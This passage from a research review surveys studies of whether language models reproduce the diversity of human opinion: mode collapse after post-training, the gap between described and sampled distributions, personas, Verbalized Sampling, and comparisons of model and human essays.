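2. For each topic, fit a profile $G_t\sim\mathrm{Dirichlet}(\alpha G_0)$. A Dirichlet distribution produces random sets of shares that add up to 1. Here the sets centre on $G_0$, and a larger $\alpha$ keeps them closer to it.
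3. For a dilemma with 32 human judgments, draw 32 individual value profiles from the profile for its topic. One might contain three values, with weights that add up to 1.
4. Put each profile in a separate prompt that tells the model to judge the dilemma entirely by those weights, then count the verdicts.

With $\alpha=10$, the setting they chose, the share of a value that averages 5.5% has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so a topic's profile can differ considerably from the general one. The profiles contain no verdicts, so a model could in principle have used its new values to justify the same verdict every time.

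The average gap fell from 22 percentage points for the panel to 8, which the paper reports as a 64.3% improvement. The models' top ten values fell from 81.6% of mentions to 51.3%. A version that used six broad moral foundations instead of the 60 values brought no improvement, so the detail in the profiles seems to matter.

The 8-point figure is probably too optimistic, because the general profile came from the same dataset and $\alpha=10$ gave the smallest gap of the five settings the researchers compared as a robustness check. The other settings gave gaps of 11.6 to 18.2 points, which were still smaller than the panel's. A fairer test used 300 new dilemmas from the forum, and there the gap fell from 24 points to 11.

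The fall from 31 points to 5 on the most divided dilemmas is harder to interpret. A model that always split its verdicts evenly would also score about 5 there, although it would do badly where people agree. A score of 5 is also lower than expected, because even with exactly the right probability of saying "acceptable", a model's 32 independent verdicts would miss an even human split by about 7 points on average. Another team therefore needs to check the result.

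The method also requires first collecting rationales from the relevant population and sorting them by topic and value. The 300 new dilemmas came from the same forum, so they can't show whether profiles from Reddit would work for people elsewhere.

Someone who asks for advice once would still see only one of the 32 verdicts, so Russo and colleagues merged several profiles into a single answer. They asked 100 people to compare merged answers with ordinary ones on five dilemmas each. Participants rated the merged answers as reflecting more perspectives (4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale) and preferred them overall in 51.6% of comparisons. Russo and colleagues report this preference as statistically significant (p = 0.032), but in 500 comparisons, chance alone would produce a margin at least that large about half the time.

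## Survey experiments: describing a distribution and sampling from it

Unlike Reddit commenters, who choose to take part, the people interviewed by survey organisations are selected to represent a population. These organisations publish the share of people who gave each answer, so researchers can check a model against known percentages. They can have the model simulate respondents or ask it for the percentages directly. Models are much better at describing a population's opinions than at reproducing them through repeated answers.

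### Three ways to get a distribution

In 2024, Meister and colleagues compared three ways of getting a distribution from a model. One uses next-token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If a question has options A to D, a researcher can look up the probabilities of those four letters and rescale them to add up to 1. The results are the shares of A, B, C and D answers the model would give if asked the question many times.

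Another way is to have the model write a sequence of thirty answers in a single reply, such as "ABBAAC...", and count how often each letter appears. The last is to ask the model for a verbalised distribution, such as "A: 40%, B: 35%, C: 15%, D: 10%".

The biased-coin test shows that the choice matters even when the model needs no knowledge of public opinion. The prompt states the coin's bias, yet the model's next-token probabilities were far off, unlike its row of flips and its written percentages. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports an extreme example from a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, which assigned "heads" a probability of 67.8% when the prompt described a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time.

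### The gap on real surveys

Meister's team then tested models on real opinions, using 100 contentious questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans, 100 questions from cross-national surveys, and new ratings from 346 people of how likely they were to read various books. The prompt named a group, such as Democrats or the people of a particular country, and the model had to match that group's answers. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Anthropic's Opus and Haiku models of the time. The table gives total variation distances, so lower is better.

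| Way of getting the distribution | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalised distribution | 0.226 | 0.291 |
| Row of thirty answers | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| Next-token probabilities | 0.455 | 0.550 |
| Even spread over the options | 0.363 | 0.363 |

Next-token probabilities did worse than an even spread in all three models for which the researchers could report them. Anyone who relied on those probabilities alone, as many earlier researchers had, would have underestimated what the models could say about public opinion. Raising the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities before the software picks a token, brought GPT-4 from 0.550 to 0.273 but made little difference to Llama 3.

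The difference between the row of answers and the verbalised distribution is harder to interpret. Meister and colleagues call it the knowledge-to-simulation gap and measure it as the percentage by which the error grows when the model writes out thirty answers instead of percentages. It ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Opus. But even thirty random draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average, so some of the gap probably comes from the small sample size.

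The researchers also asked people to guess the distributions. On the Pew questions and the books, people's guesses were less accurate than the models', with an average distance of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's verbalised distributions and 0.219 for Opus's. But people are a weak benchmark, since they are known to be poor judges of what the other political party thinks. The researchers point out that nobody would accept a survey based on participants' guesses about other people.

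Every model except GPT-3.5 did better when the prompt included the group's actual answers to five similar questions than when it included only a persona describing the group. Personas alone tended to produce stereotyped answers.

### One answer in every call

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time, so the instruction did affect the answer. In another test, the model was supposed to give 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. It gave 1 in every call, avoiding the excluded numbers but never giving 5.

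GPT-4o was no better at choosing numbers when the prompt didn't state a distribution. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model gave 37 in 52% of calls.

Temperature can't fix a collapse this complete. A model first computes a score for each option, and the ratio between two options' probabilities depends on the difference $g$ between their scores and the temperature $T$:

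$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=e^{g/T}$$

For the 70/30 request, $g$ was 14.75. At the usual temperature of $T = 1$, A is then about 2.5 million times as likely as B. To get a ratio of 70 to 30, $T$ would have to be $14.75/\ln(7/3)$, or about 17, but OpenAI's software allows at most 2. Without any instruction about percentages, $g$ was 6.5, so asking for a mixture made the model's answer more lopsided.

A model with no record of its other replies can still answer A 70% of the time, instead of always giving A as the likelier outcome, because the software that picks the tokens supplies the randomness. The model only has to give A a probability of 0.7, and its verbalised distributions indicate that it can work with that number.

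### The same failure with simulated respondents

Many researchers simulate a survey by asking a model to answer as each of many personas and counting the answers. Jang and colleagues tested this method on 100 Pew questions with five-point answer scales. They wrote 100 personas from real combinations of race, sex, age, education, income and party, and asked GPT-4o to answer each question once as each persona. The distance from the Pew results was 0.46. It was 0.22 when they left out the personas and asked for the distribution in a single request.

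They then took 100 pairs of a persona and a question and repeated each 50 times. In 57 pairs the answer never changed, and in 80 the most common answer appeared in more than 90% of calls. A persona with six traits stands for everyone who shares them, so the method loses the disagreement among those people. The repetition would be harmless if each persona stood for one individual, since a real person would also mostly repeat an answer.

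The choice of personas does not explain the error. When the researchers drew personas from the people who had answered each question, the distance was 0.48, statistically indistinguishable from the original result. Russo's team likewise found that estimated demographics did not bring models closer to the human split on moral dilemmas.

Ignorance of the topic does not explain it either, because the model's error in describing opinion on a question was almost uncorrelated with its personas' error on that question. Even on the 25 questions it described worst, the description had a distance of 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the personas.

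Because GPT-4o is an old model, the team repeated the tests with stated distributions on five others: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and versions of Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek. The collapse was weaker in GPT-5.4, which gave the more likely answer in 77% of calls when the target was 70%, although it was less accurate on other distributions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still gave the same answer every time. In 200 calls asking for a number from 1 to 100, GPT-5.4 produced 59 different numbers and Sonnet 4.5 produced 47. All five models came within 0.05 of the target when they wrote a list of answers in one reply.

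### Prompts that tried to correct it

A better prompt might get a model to sample from a distribution it can describe. Jang's team tried seven corrections with GPT-4o on five stated distributions. With a plain request, the average distance was 0.52. Naming mode collapse in the prompt and telling the model to counteract it left the distance at 0.52. Giving the model twenty examples of correct draws lowered it to 0.50, and giving it a report of its own past results lowered it to 0.47. Silent step-by-step reasoning worked best, but the distance was still 0.43.

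The most instructive failure came from a prompt that spelled out a standard sampling procedure:

1. Lay the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so that for a 70/30 split A covers 0 to 0.7 and B covers 0.7 to 1.
2. Pick a random number between 0 and 1.
3. Give the option whose stretch contains the number.

On the 70/30 task, the model carried out the last step correctly every time, but the "random" numbers it picked were all between 0.23 and 0.65, so they always fell in A's range. The procedure needs a source of random numbers, which the model lacks. When the model wrote out the percentages and ordinary software sampled answers from them, the average distance was 0.03.

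Asking for a list of twenty answers worked equally well, but this is not evidence that the model can sample. With a list of one, the failure returned in full. With lists of five or more, the shares were much closer to the target, but the model put the answers in nearly the same order each time, which independent draws would not do. The list is another way of describing the distribution, and it is useful to someone who wants to see the spread of answers.

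### Varying the wording and the order

Some uses need a separate answer from each persona, for example when simulated people later talk to one another. For these, Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. The distance on the Pew questions fell from 0.46 to 0.36 with the same number of calls.

Changes in order and phrasing produced nearly all of this gain. In a test on 13 questions, varying the spaces, punctuation and opening words instead produced only 13% of it. The method therefore exploits a model's sensitivity to the order of the options, which format experiments treat as a fault.

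When a model starts from a single answer, almost any added variety would reduce the distance, so the researchers checked whether the new answers were just noise. Noise should blur the difference between Democratic and Republican personas, but on the 25 questions that allowed a comparison, the correlation between the personas' party gap and the real one rose from 0.57 to 0.68. The gain seems real but partial, and the distance of 0.36 is still much worse than the 0.22 from a single request for the distribution.

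### Where the collapse arises

Most of the evidence points to post-training. Jang and colleagues studied its effect in OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released every intermediate version. At each stage, they measured the average distance between the model's samples and five stated distributions.

| Version of OLMo-2 | What the stage adds | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
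| Base model | Learns to continue text | 0.236 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitates example replies | 0.321 |
| Preference optimisation | Favours replies that raters or other models preferred | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning | Earns rewards for answers that software can check | 0.442 |

Each stage made sampling worse, but the stages build on one another, so the table can't show what any of them would do alone. In the Qwen2.5 family, the base model had a distance of 0.203. Further training on a large amount of text, mostly computer code, did not make sampling worse (0.168), but the version trained to follow instructions had a distance of 0.540.

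Base models often can't follow a bare instruction, so the researchers had shown them three worked examples, which might have given them an advantage. To rule this out, the team kept the prompt fixed and changed only the model. They took the difference $\tau$ between the weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts) before and after post-training, and added a fraction $\alpha$ of it to the base model:

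$$\theta=\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\tau$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the base model and $\alpha=1$ the post-trained one. In Qwen2.5, the distance rose from 0.198 at $\alpha=0$ to 0.459 at $\alpha=1$, and to 0.519 at $\alpha=1.25$, which extrapolates past the post-trained weights. This is strong evidence that the change in weights causes the decline, although it comes from small models with publicly available base versions.

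*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can reduce or increase variety, depending on the model and the data, and that a model can end up more varied than its target. The decline at that stage in OLMo-2 may therefore reflect its particular training examples. The paper reports that preference optimisation tends to reduce variety more consistently.

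Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer an explanation for the effect of preference training. When people compare two replies, they tend to prefer familiar-sounding text, even if the replies are equally good. The team checked this on 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct, and found that raters gave higher helpfulness scores to the text that a base model considered more likely. If a reward includes such a preference, with strength $\alpha$ (a different quantity from the fraction above), the best policy for the model among equally good replies is

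$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the base model's probability of reply $y$ and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model close to its base version. Since $\gamma$ is greater than 1, likely replies become even more likely. Suppose a base model gives two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time. With $\gamma=5$, those shares become 88% and 12%.

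The argument explains how mode collapse could happen even if developers optimised human preferences perfectly, but it doesn't explain the decline in OLMo-2 before preference training began. Jang and colleagues also found the collapse in a Mistral model whose developers describe only supervised fine-tuning, so preferences are unlikely to be the whole cause.

### Base models sample, post-trained models describe

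If post-training damages sampling, researchers who want varied answers might use base models instead. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested this on their Pew questions about the economy, using three pairs of base and post-trained models. An even spread of answers would score 0.271.

| Model pair | Sampled, base | Sampled, post-trained | Verbalised, base | Verbalised, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
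| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Base models sampled better in every pair, even though the post-trained models ran at a high temperature to encourage variety. Post-trained models gave better descriptions in two pairs, and the 7B pair nearly tied.

The comparison within each pair makes the base models' sampling look more successful than it was. They did better than a uniform distribution in only 11 of 21 combinations of model and group. By Wasserstein distance they did better in 20 of 21, so their errors tended to fall on neighbouring options. The model that sorted their free-text replies agreed only moderately well with a human expert, so the sorting may have added error.

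The best result came from a description by Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote percentages with an average distance of 0.142, about half that of an even spread. Developers of frontier models don't release base versions, so there is no matching figure for one, and the trade-off between sampling and describing might differ in the largest models.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) found a similar pattern on tasks from behavioural science, where most general-purpose models matched people more closely when they described the distribution than when they sampled from it. Models trained on records of human behaviour tended to do better at sampling. Centaur, a version of Llama trained on psychology experiments, which also lacked the bias toward "no", ranked second at sampling and last at describing. Post-training can preserve variety if its data contain variety, but the resulting model may be worse at describing what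 people think.

### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues based a general prompting method, called Verbalized Sampling, on the gap. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with a probability, instead of one joke. In a longer version of the prompt, the user tells the model to sample from the full distribution, or only from replies with a probability below 0.10 to get unusual ones.

The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. For a request for a joke, that is one particular joke, but for a request for a set of jokes with probabilities, it is a varied set in proportions that resemble those in the base model's training text.

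In one test, a plain request for the names of US states mostly produced California and Texas. The probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote out closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. On poems, stories and jokes, the method increased the variety of meanings 1.6 to 2.1 times over a plain request and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Larger models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained more than their smaller versions, and accuracy on factual questions did not fall.

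How often a view appears online can differ from the share of people who hold it, so a model could match web text perfectly and still misrepresent public opinion. For questions of opinion, survey data are therefore the more relevant check. On the 100 Pew questions, Jang and colleagues found a distance of 0.23 with Verbalized Sampling and 0.22 with their own request for the distribution, a difference within chance. Similar results are expected because the two prompts ask for nearly the same thing on a multiple-choice question.

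The probabilities may add little variety, so someone who just wants to see the alternatives can ask for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a simple request for all possible answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, the simple request covered 92.8% of the valid answers and a version with probabilities covered 87.2%. With Llama 8B, the version with probabilities was slightly ahead.

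The method also works only if the model can write sensible probabilities. The small Qwen model that Arabi and colleagues used could usually identify the type of distribution in the prompt, but the probabilities it wrote for individual outcomes were about as wrong as its samples.

### How accurate current descriptions are

A total variation distance of 0.2 gives little sense of whether a description is good enough to use. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, express accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally good estimate. Let $\theta_k$ be the true share of people who choose option $k$. A random sample of $n$ people has an expected squared error, added up over the options, of $V/n$, where

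$$V=\sum_k\theta_k(1-\theta_k)$$

If the model's average squared error is $G$, the model is worth $r=V/G$ respondents, with $V$ also averaged over the questions.

On 961 questions from seven survey programmes, sixteen models described the distribution of answers about as accurately as a poll of 6 to 23 respondents would. Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate. Giving every option an equal share was as accurate as a poll of 4.4 respondents, so current models' descriptions clearly contain information about public opinion, but only as much as a very small poll. On a question that splits people 60/40, a poll of 23 respondents has a typical error of about 10 percentage points per option, and a poll of 4.4 has a typical error of about 23 points.

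Some of the models' results on the older surveys may reflect memorized data. Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely cited American survey, and between 13 and 79 on the other programmes. The team therefore collected 250 questions from polls conducted in October and November 2026, after the models' training. On these the models were worth 7 to 49 respondents, with Fable 5.2 again first. Most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models do better, so the higher scores on them don't show that memory was irrelevant to the older results. On surveys covering Africa and Latin America, even Fable 5.2 was worth only 17 respondents.

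The averages also hide large errors on some questions. Fable 5.2 did better than 23 respondents would on three-quarters of the older questions, but the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of its total squared error. A user who sees a single set of percentages can't tell whether the question belongs to that tenth.

Using personas did not consistently improve on asking a model to describe the distribution directly. When Bang and colleagues averaged the answers of sixteen personas for each question, GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates went from being worth 20.3 respondents to 16.0, and Fable 5.2's from 23.2 to 22.0, while those of a small Qwen model rose from 7.0 to 7.5. The loss for Fable 5.2 is far smaller than the one Jang's team found in GPT-4o. Newer models may be better at playing varied respondents, but the studies used different questions, prompts and error measures, so comparing them can't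 show whether this is true.

Combining different models also helped little. Even with the best possible weights, all sixteen together were only as accurate as a survey of 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best model alone. When Fable 5.2's estimate of a share was off by more than five percentage points, the second-best model erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Agreement between two assistants about what the public thinks is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

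Adding real poll data to the prompt did help. On a set of weekly American polls, Fable 5.2's estimates were equivalent to a sample of 31 respondents without this data, 38.5 when the prompt included the results of three other questions from the same poll, and about 50 when it included half the poll. This extends the 2024 finding about five example questions to current models, and it suggests that missing information limits models more than poor instructions do.

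### When the description and the answer disagree

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, object to judging a model by the distributions it describes. They compared the verbalised distributions of Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and OLMo 3.1 32B with the same models' next-token probabilities on the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. The option with the highest percentage in the description was also the model's own most likely answer on only 56% to 68% of questions. A good score for the description would therefore be weak evidence of what users get when they ask the model for its answer.

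The descriptions and the next-token probabilities identified a country's most popular answer about equally well. The descriptions scored better because their spread was closer to that of the human answers. On a scale from 0 (all the weight on one option) to 1 (an even spread), the human answers averaged 0.77. The next-token probabilities were much too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51, while the descriptions were slightly too flat, at 0.83 to 0.87.

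A flat description can make a model seem to represent divided countries well even if it uses no information about any country. Suppose a model gives 25% to each of four options for every country. Its total variation distance is only 0.05 for a country where people split 30/25/25/20, but 0.45 for one where they split 70/20/5/5.

This may explain an odd result in the team's earlier paper, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025), which scored models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, only on their descriptions. The models scored surprisingly high on Mongolia and Slovakia, and the team suggested that the models might have picked up indirect signals from regional media. In the 2026 study, Mongolia ranked second of 66 for OLMo, whose training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Opinion in Mongolia is close to evenly spread, so a flat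 description fits it.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues mix the two distributions:

$$D=w\,D_{\text{next-token}}+(1-w)\,D_{\text{verbalised}}$$

The weight $w$ is chosen to keep the mixture close to the description while usually leaving the model's own top answer first. Suppose the next-token probabilities are 95% for A and 5% for B, while the description gives A 40% and B 60%. With $w=0.3$, the mixture gives A 56.5% and B 43.5%, so A still ranks first.

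Across six models and the three datasets from Meister's study, the mixture matched the model's own top answer 95.6% of the time, up from 71.6% for the description. Its distance from the human answers rose from 0.288 to 0.338. For OLMo, Mongolia dropped from second to tenth place.

The high agreement is largely built in, because the method penalises mixtures that put another answer first. A researcher who wants one distribution that reflects both a model's behaviour and its description of a group may prefer the mixture, but a user who wants to know how divided the public is has no reason to, since it moves the percentages further from the survey to fit an answer the user didn't ask for. The objection does apply to anyone who takes a good description as proof that the model's ordinary answers have become less one-sided.

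### Training a model to sample what it states

Arabi and colleagues try to close the gap by training the model with a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers the same prompt many times, and training makes the better-than-average answers more likely. This is hard to apply to a request for a 70/30 split because no single answer is right or wrong, and only the whole group of answers can match the target. If every answer in the group gets the same score, none is better than average and the model learns nothing.

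Their solution scores each answer by how scarce it is in the rest of the group. If answer $i$ is option $x_i$, its reward is

$$A_i=2\left(q(x_i)-\hat p_{-i}(x_i)\right)$$

where $q(x_i)$ is the target share of that option and $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is its share among the other answers. Take a 70/30 target and 64 answers, of which 61 are A and 3 are B. For each A, 60 of the other 63 answers are also A, so the reward is $2(0.70-0.95)$, or about −0.5. For each B, the reward is $2(0.30-0.03)$, or about +0.5. Training therefore makes B more common until the shares approach the target. It does need some variety to start from, because if all 64 answers were A they would all get the same reward.

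The team trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on five types of distribution, including single tosses of a biased coin and the number of successes in a series of trials. They report how much farther the model's samples were from the target distribution than a perfect sampler's would be by chance with the same number of draws. On types of distribution absent from training, this excess fell from 0.589 to 0.376, so most of it remained.

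Results were better on opinion questions. Training the model on urn draws and country-level survey answers stated in the prompt reduced the excess by 80% to 92% on new prompts of the same kinds, and by 61% to 72% on the book preferences from Meister's study, which were not used in training. The model's score on a broad knowledge test dropped slightly, by 2.1 percentage points.

In most of these tests the prompt supplied the correct percentages, so the model only had to follow them. When the researchers removed the percentages and left the model to infer them from context, such as the respondents' country, the excess still fell by 56% to 69%. This result is more relevant to users, who rarely know the distribution in advance. The result comes from one small model and from questions with at most six options. The reward requires a fixed set of answers to count. Arabi and colleagues leave extending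 it to free text as the next step, since two differently worded replies may express the same opinion.

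## Experiments on open-ended answers: instructions, personas and discussion

People usually ask a chat assistant for an answer in its own words, so there are no fixed options to count. To measure how many views such answers contain, researchers have to break them into separate opinions and decide which of these express the same view.

### Personas, formats and instructions compared

Companies that simulate groups of people with language models tend to make the personas more detailed and the conversations more elaborate at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change adds variety. Yao (2026) tested the two changes separately in *More Is Not More*. The experiment used 100 questions that users had asked a chatbot, such as why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women. Seven models answered them in March and April 2026: GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick,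 Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.6 Plus and DeepSeek's chat model.

The personas were 20 invented Americans. Yao compared five levels of detail:

- **None:** the model is told only that it is a helpful assistant.
- **Role:** one sentence gives an occupation, such as elementary school teacher.
- **Basic:** the prompt adds a name, age, race, gender and location, so the teacher becomes Sarah Johnson, a 34-year-old Black woman in Atlanta.
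- **Mid:** education, income, marital status, religion and politics bring the description to about 60 words.
- **Pro:** a life story adds roughly 150 words.

The personas also responded in three formats. In the simplest, each persona answered once. In the interview format, each answered and then received the follow-up "What else do you think about this topic?" twice. In the group format, five personas held a three-round discussion and could read one another's contributions from the second round on.

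Another model, DeepSeek V3.2, extracted opinions from every reply, defined as statements that somebody could agree or disagree with. It left out plain facts, practical instructions and empty hedges such as "It's complex". Human annotators checked a sample of 398 and found 98.2% of the extractions correct, but this check doesn't measure how many opinions the model missed.

Yao then used an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers (a vector) so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. For $N$ opinions with vectors $v_1,\dots,v_N$, the main measure of variety is the average distance between pairs:

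$$\mathrm{MPD}=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(v_i,v_j)\bigr)$$

It is 0 when all the vectors point in the same direction. Opinions can be far apart and still fall into only a few types, so Yao also grouped similar opinions into categories and counted the categories in samples of equal size.

Giving the model a one-sentence occupation produced most of the gain in variety. For every model, replies from 20 different occupations were more varied than 20 replies to the plain prompt on about 80 or more of the 100 questions. Adding demographic details did not consistently help, and with Gemini, Kimi and GPT-5.4 mini, the details reduced variety on about as many questions as they increased it. People who compared matched sets of replies judged the occupation replies broader in 38.1% of cases and the replies with added demographic details broader in 28.6%, but the difference was not statistically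 significant. Yao suggests that demographic details may push a model toward a stereotype, though whether personas resemble the groups they represent is a separate question.

Personas increased the variety across replies but reduced the number of opinions in each one, so someone who reads only one reply will probably see fewer opinions if it uses a persona. Without a persona, 20 replies contained 338 opinions on average, or about 17 each. With full life stories, 20 replies contained 204, or about 10 each. The persona replies together still covered 13% to 61% more categories in equal-sized samples.

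Adding "Please consider diverse perspectives when responding" had a negligible effect, as did raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 or mentioning that respondents vary in age, gender, income and so on. Giving the model one of five personalities, such as "skeptical, independent-minded", produced about 37% of the gain from giving it an occupation. This comparison slightly favors occupations, because there were 20 of them and only five personalities.

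### Interviews and group discussions

The effect of personas also depended on the format. The table shows how much variety increased between no persona and a full life story.

| Format | Increase in average distance | Increase in opinion categories |
|---|---|---|
| Single replies | 13.6% | 46% |
| Interviews | 11.5% | 82% |
| Group discussions | 11.9% | 15% |

In interviews, each persona could develop its own line of thought, while personas in a group tended to converge once they could read what the others had written. Telling the group to disagree or to cover more ground did not increase the average distance, but telling it to agree reduced it.

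Group discussions did produce opinions that interviews missed, and vice versa. On average, 79% of the opinion categories in one format had no close match in the other. Even two random halves of the plain replies differed in about 30% of their categories, so Yao attributes about 50 percentage points to the format and recommends combining formats. The true effect may be smaller, because the 30% baseline comes from replies without personas, which vary less. Two interviews with the same personas might differ by more than 30%.

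The main limitation of Yao's experiment is that it has no human answers to compare with, so an implausible or irrelevant opinion would count as added variety. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares book reviews written by models with reviews written by people. Personas again worked better than a higher temperature. With personas, Gemini 2.5 covered 98.0% of the topics that human reviewers raised, and GPT-4 covered 62.7%. But every model covered a considerably smaller share of the human perspectives, which depend on how reviewers combine those topics.

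### Essays by people and models in the same debates

Kim and colleagues compared models' arguments with those in 195 *New York Times* debates, which contain 1,039 essays by invited writers. They had five models from different companies write essays on the same questions, and used Gemini 3 Flash to identify each essay's main argument and judge which arguments substantially overlapped. On a sample of 100 pairs, Gemini's judgments about overlap agreed with each of two human annotators 93% of the time.

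An argument counts as unique if it overlaps with no other argument in its group. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so the researchers calculated what would happen in samples of the same size, $m$. If argument $i$ overlaps with $d_i$ others in a group $G$, the expected share of unique arguments is

$$U_m(G)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}\binom{|G|-1-d_i}{m-1}\Big/\binom{|G|-1}{m-1}$$

Suppose nine people write essays and two of them make the same argument. If a random sample of five includes one of the two, there is a 50% chance that it leaves out the other, so each of these arguments contributes one half to the total.

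By this measure, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments. The models' figure is based on one typical argument from each of the five, so it shows how often models from different companies make the same case. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping essential hygiene but no longer trying to make everything sterile. Only two of the nine human writers made that argument. Others wrote about religious purification or how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures.

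The editors presumably invited writers with different points of view, so a random group of people might have repeated one another more. Their selection is unlikely to explain a gap this large, and it doesn't explain why five models chose the same argument. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the result either, since in six *Boston Review* forums published between May 2025 and February 2026, 84.0% of human arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models'.

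### What a request for varied essays changed

Kim's team then asked each model for a set of essays that varied as much as possible in claims, support and structure. This is a much stronger request than Yao's one-line instruction, and it worked better. The share of unique arguments within each model's set ranged from 45% for GPT to 82% for Gemini.

Much of that variety had no counterpart in the human essays. Depending on the model, only 47.6% to 60.3% of its arguments substantially overlapped with anything a human writer had said. In the cleanliness debate, for example, one model argued that sterility is a barrier to human connection, which none of the nine writers had suggested. Each model also missed about half of the distinct human arguments. Combined, the five models recovered 73.9% of them, finding 98.1% of the arguments made by several people but only 67.8% of those made by one person.

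An argument missing from the human essays isn't necessarily one that people would reject, because each debate had only about five human writers and a sixth might have made it. The comparison therefore gives stronger evidence of what the models omit than of what they wrongly add.

The request had less effect on the arguments in the essays. It removed a slight tilt toward the proposition, which 56.1% of the plain essays had supported, but the models still took strong positions less often than people did.

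| | Human essays | Plain request | Request for varied essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays with a strong stance | 76.1% | 63.4% | 66.4% |
| Unique supporting arguments | 41.0% | 9.1% | 22.9% |

A careful writer may have good reason to hedge. But if model essays take weaker stances, a set of them can be evenly balanced and still lack the strongest version of either side. The stance labels are less reliable than the overlap judgments, because one of the researchers agreed with the automated judge's labels on only 14 of 20 essays.

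The figures for supporting arguments come from 16 debates in which people and models made the same main argument, so a difference in position can't explain them. Human writers more often cited a particular case, such as Hurricane Sandy in an argument about flood protection, while models more often relied on general principles, such as the cost that a company's poor cybersecurity imposes on the public.

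Asking the model to imitate a specific person did not restore the missing variety. The researchers supplied one human writer's main argument, biography and tone, and asked the model to write from that perspective. When the same model imitated different writers, an average of 18.4% of its supporting arguments were unique. A persona appears to affect which side a model takes more than it affects the reasons the model gives.

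The way developers evaluate models may make the problem worse. Kim and colleagues had six automated evaluators, two of them reward models trained on human preferences, compare essays making common arguments with essays making unique ones. All six favoured the common arguments, in 59% to 75% of debates. Training models to score well on such evaluators may therefore teach them to avoid unusual arguments. This would fit the preference for familiar text that Zhang's team proposed as a cause of mode collapse.

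### Generating claims before answering

A model could also consider several viewpoints first and then give a single answer. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, tested this idea with a method called ClaimSim. It predicts how a particular person answered a survey question:

1. For each of the person's characteristics, such as sex or education, the model generates five claims about the question.
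2. The model summarises the five claims and notes where they agree or conflict.
3. The model reads all the summaries and the full profile, reasons step by step, and chooses an answer.

The researchers compared ClaimSim with a direct question and with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, using GPT-4o mini, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4. They used 100 people's answers to 16 World Values Survey questions on gender, politics and religion.

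ClaimSim spread the answers over more options, but this did not reliably bring them closer to human answers. Across nine comparisons (three models on three topics), ClaimSim came closest to the human distribution of the three methods in five and was furthest from it in four. For GPT-4o mini, the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.70 to 0.47 on religion but rose from 0.63 to 0.96 on politics. Averaged over all nine comparisons, ClaimSim was no closer than the direct question, with a distance of 0.59 against 0.57. All three methods predicted individual answers only slightly better than chance.

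The method requires varied claims, but on half the questions the claims all supported the same side, whatever the person's characteristics. For example, every claim supported allowing a government to keep people under video surveillance in public. Even conflicting claims did not always lead to a correct prediction. One man had agreed that a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. The claim based on his sex supported this view and the one based on his education opposed it, but the model wrongly predicted that he would disagree.

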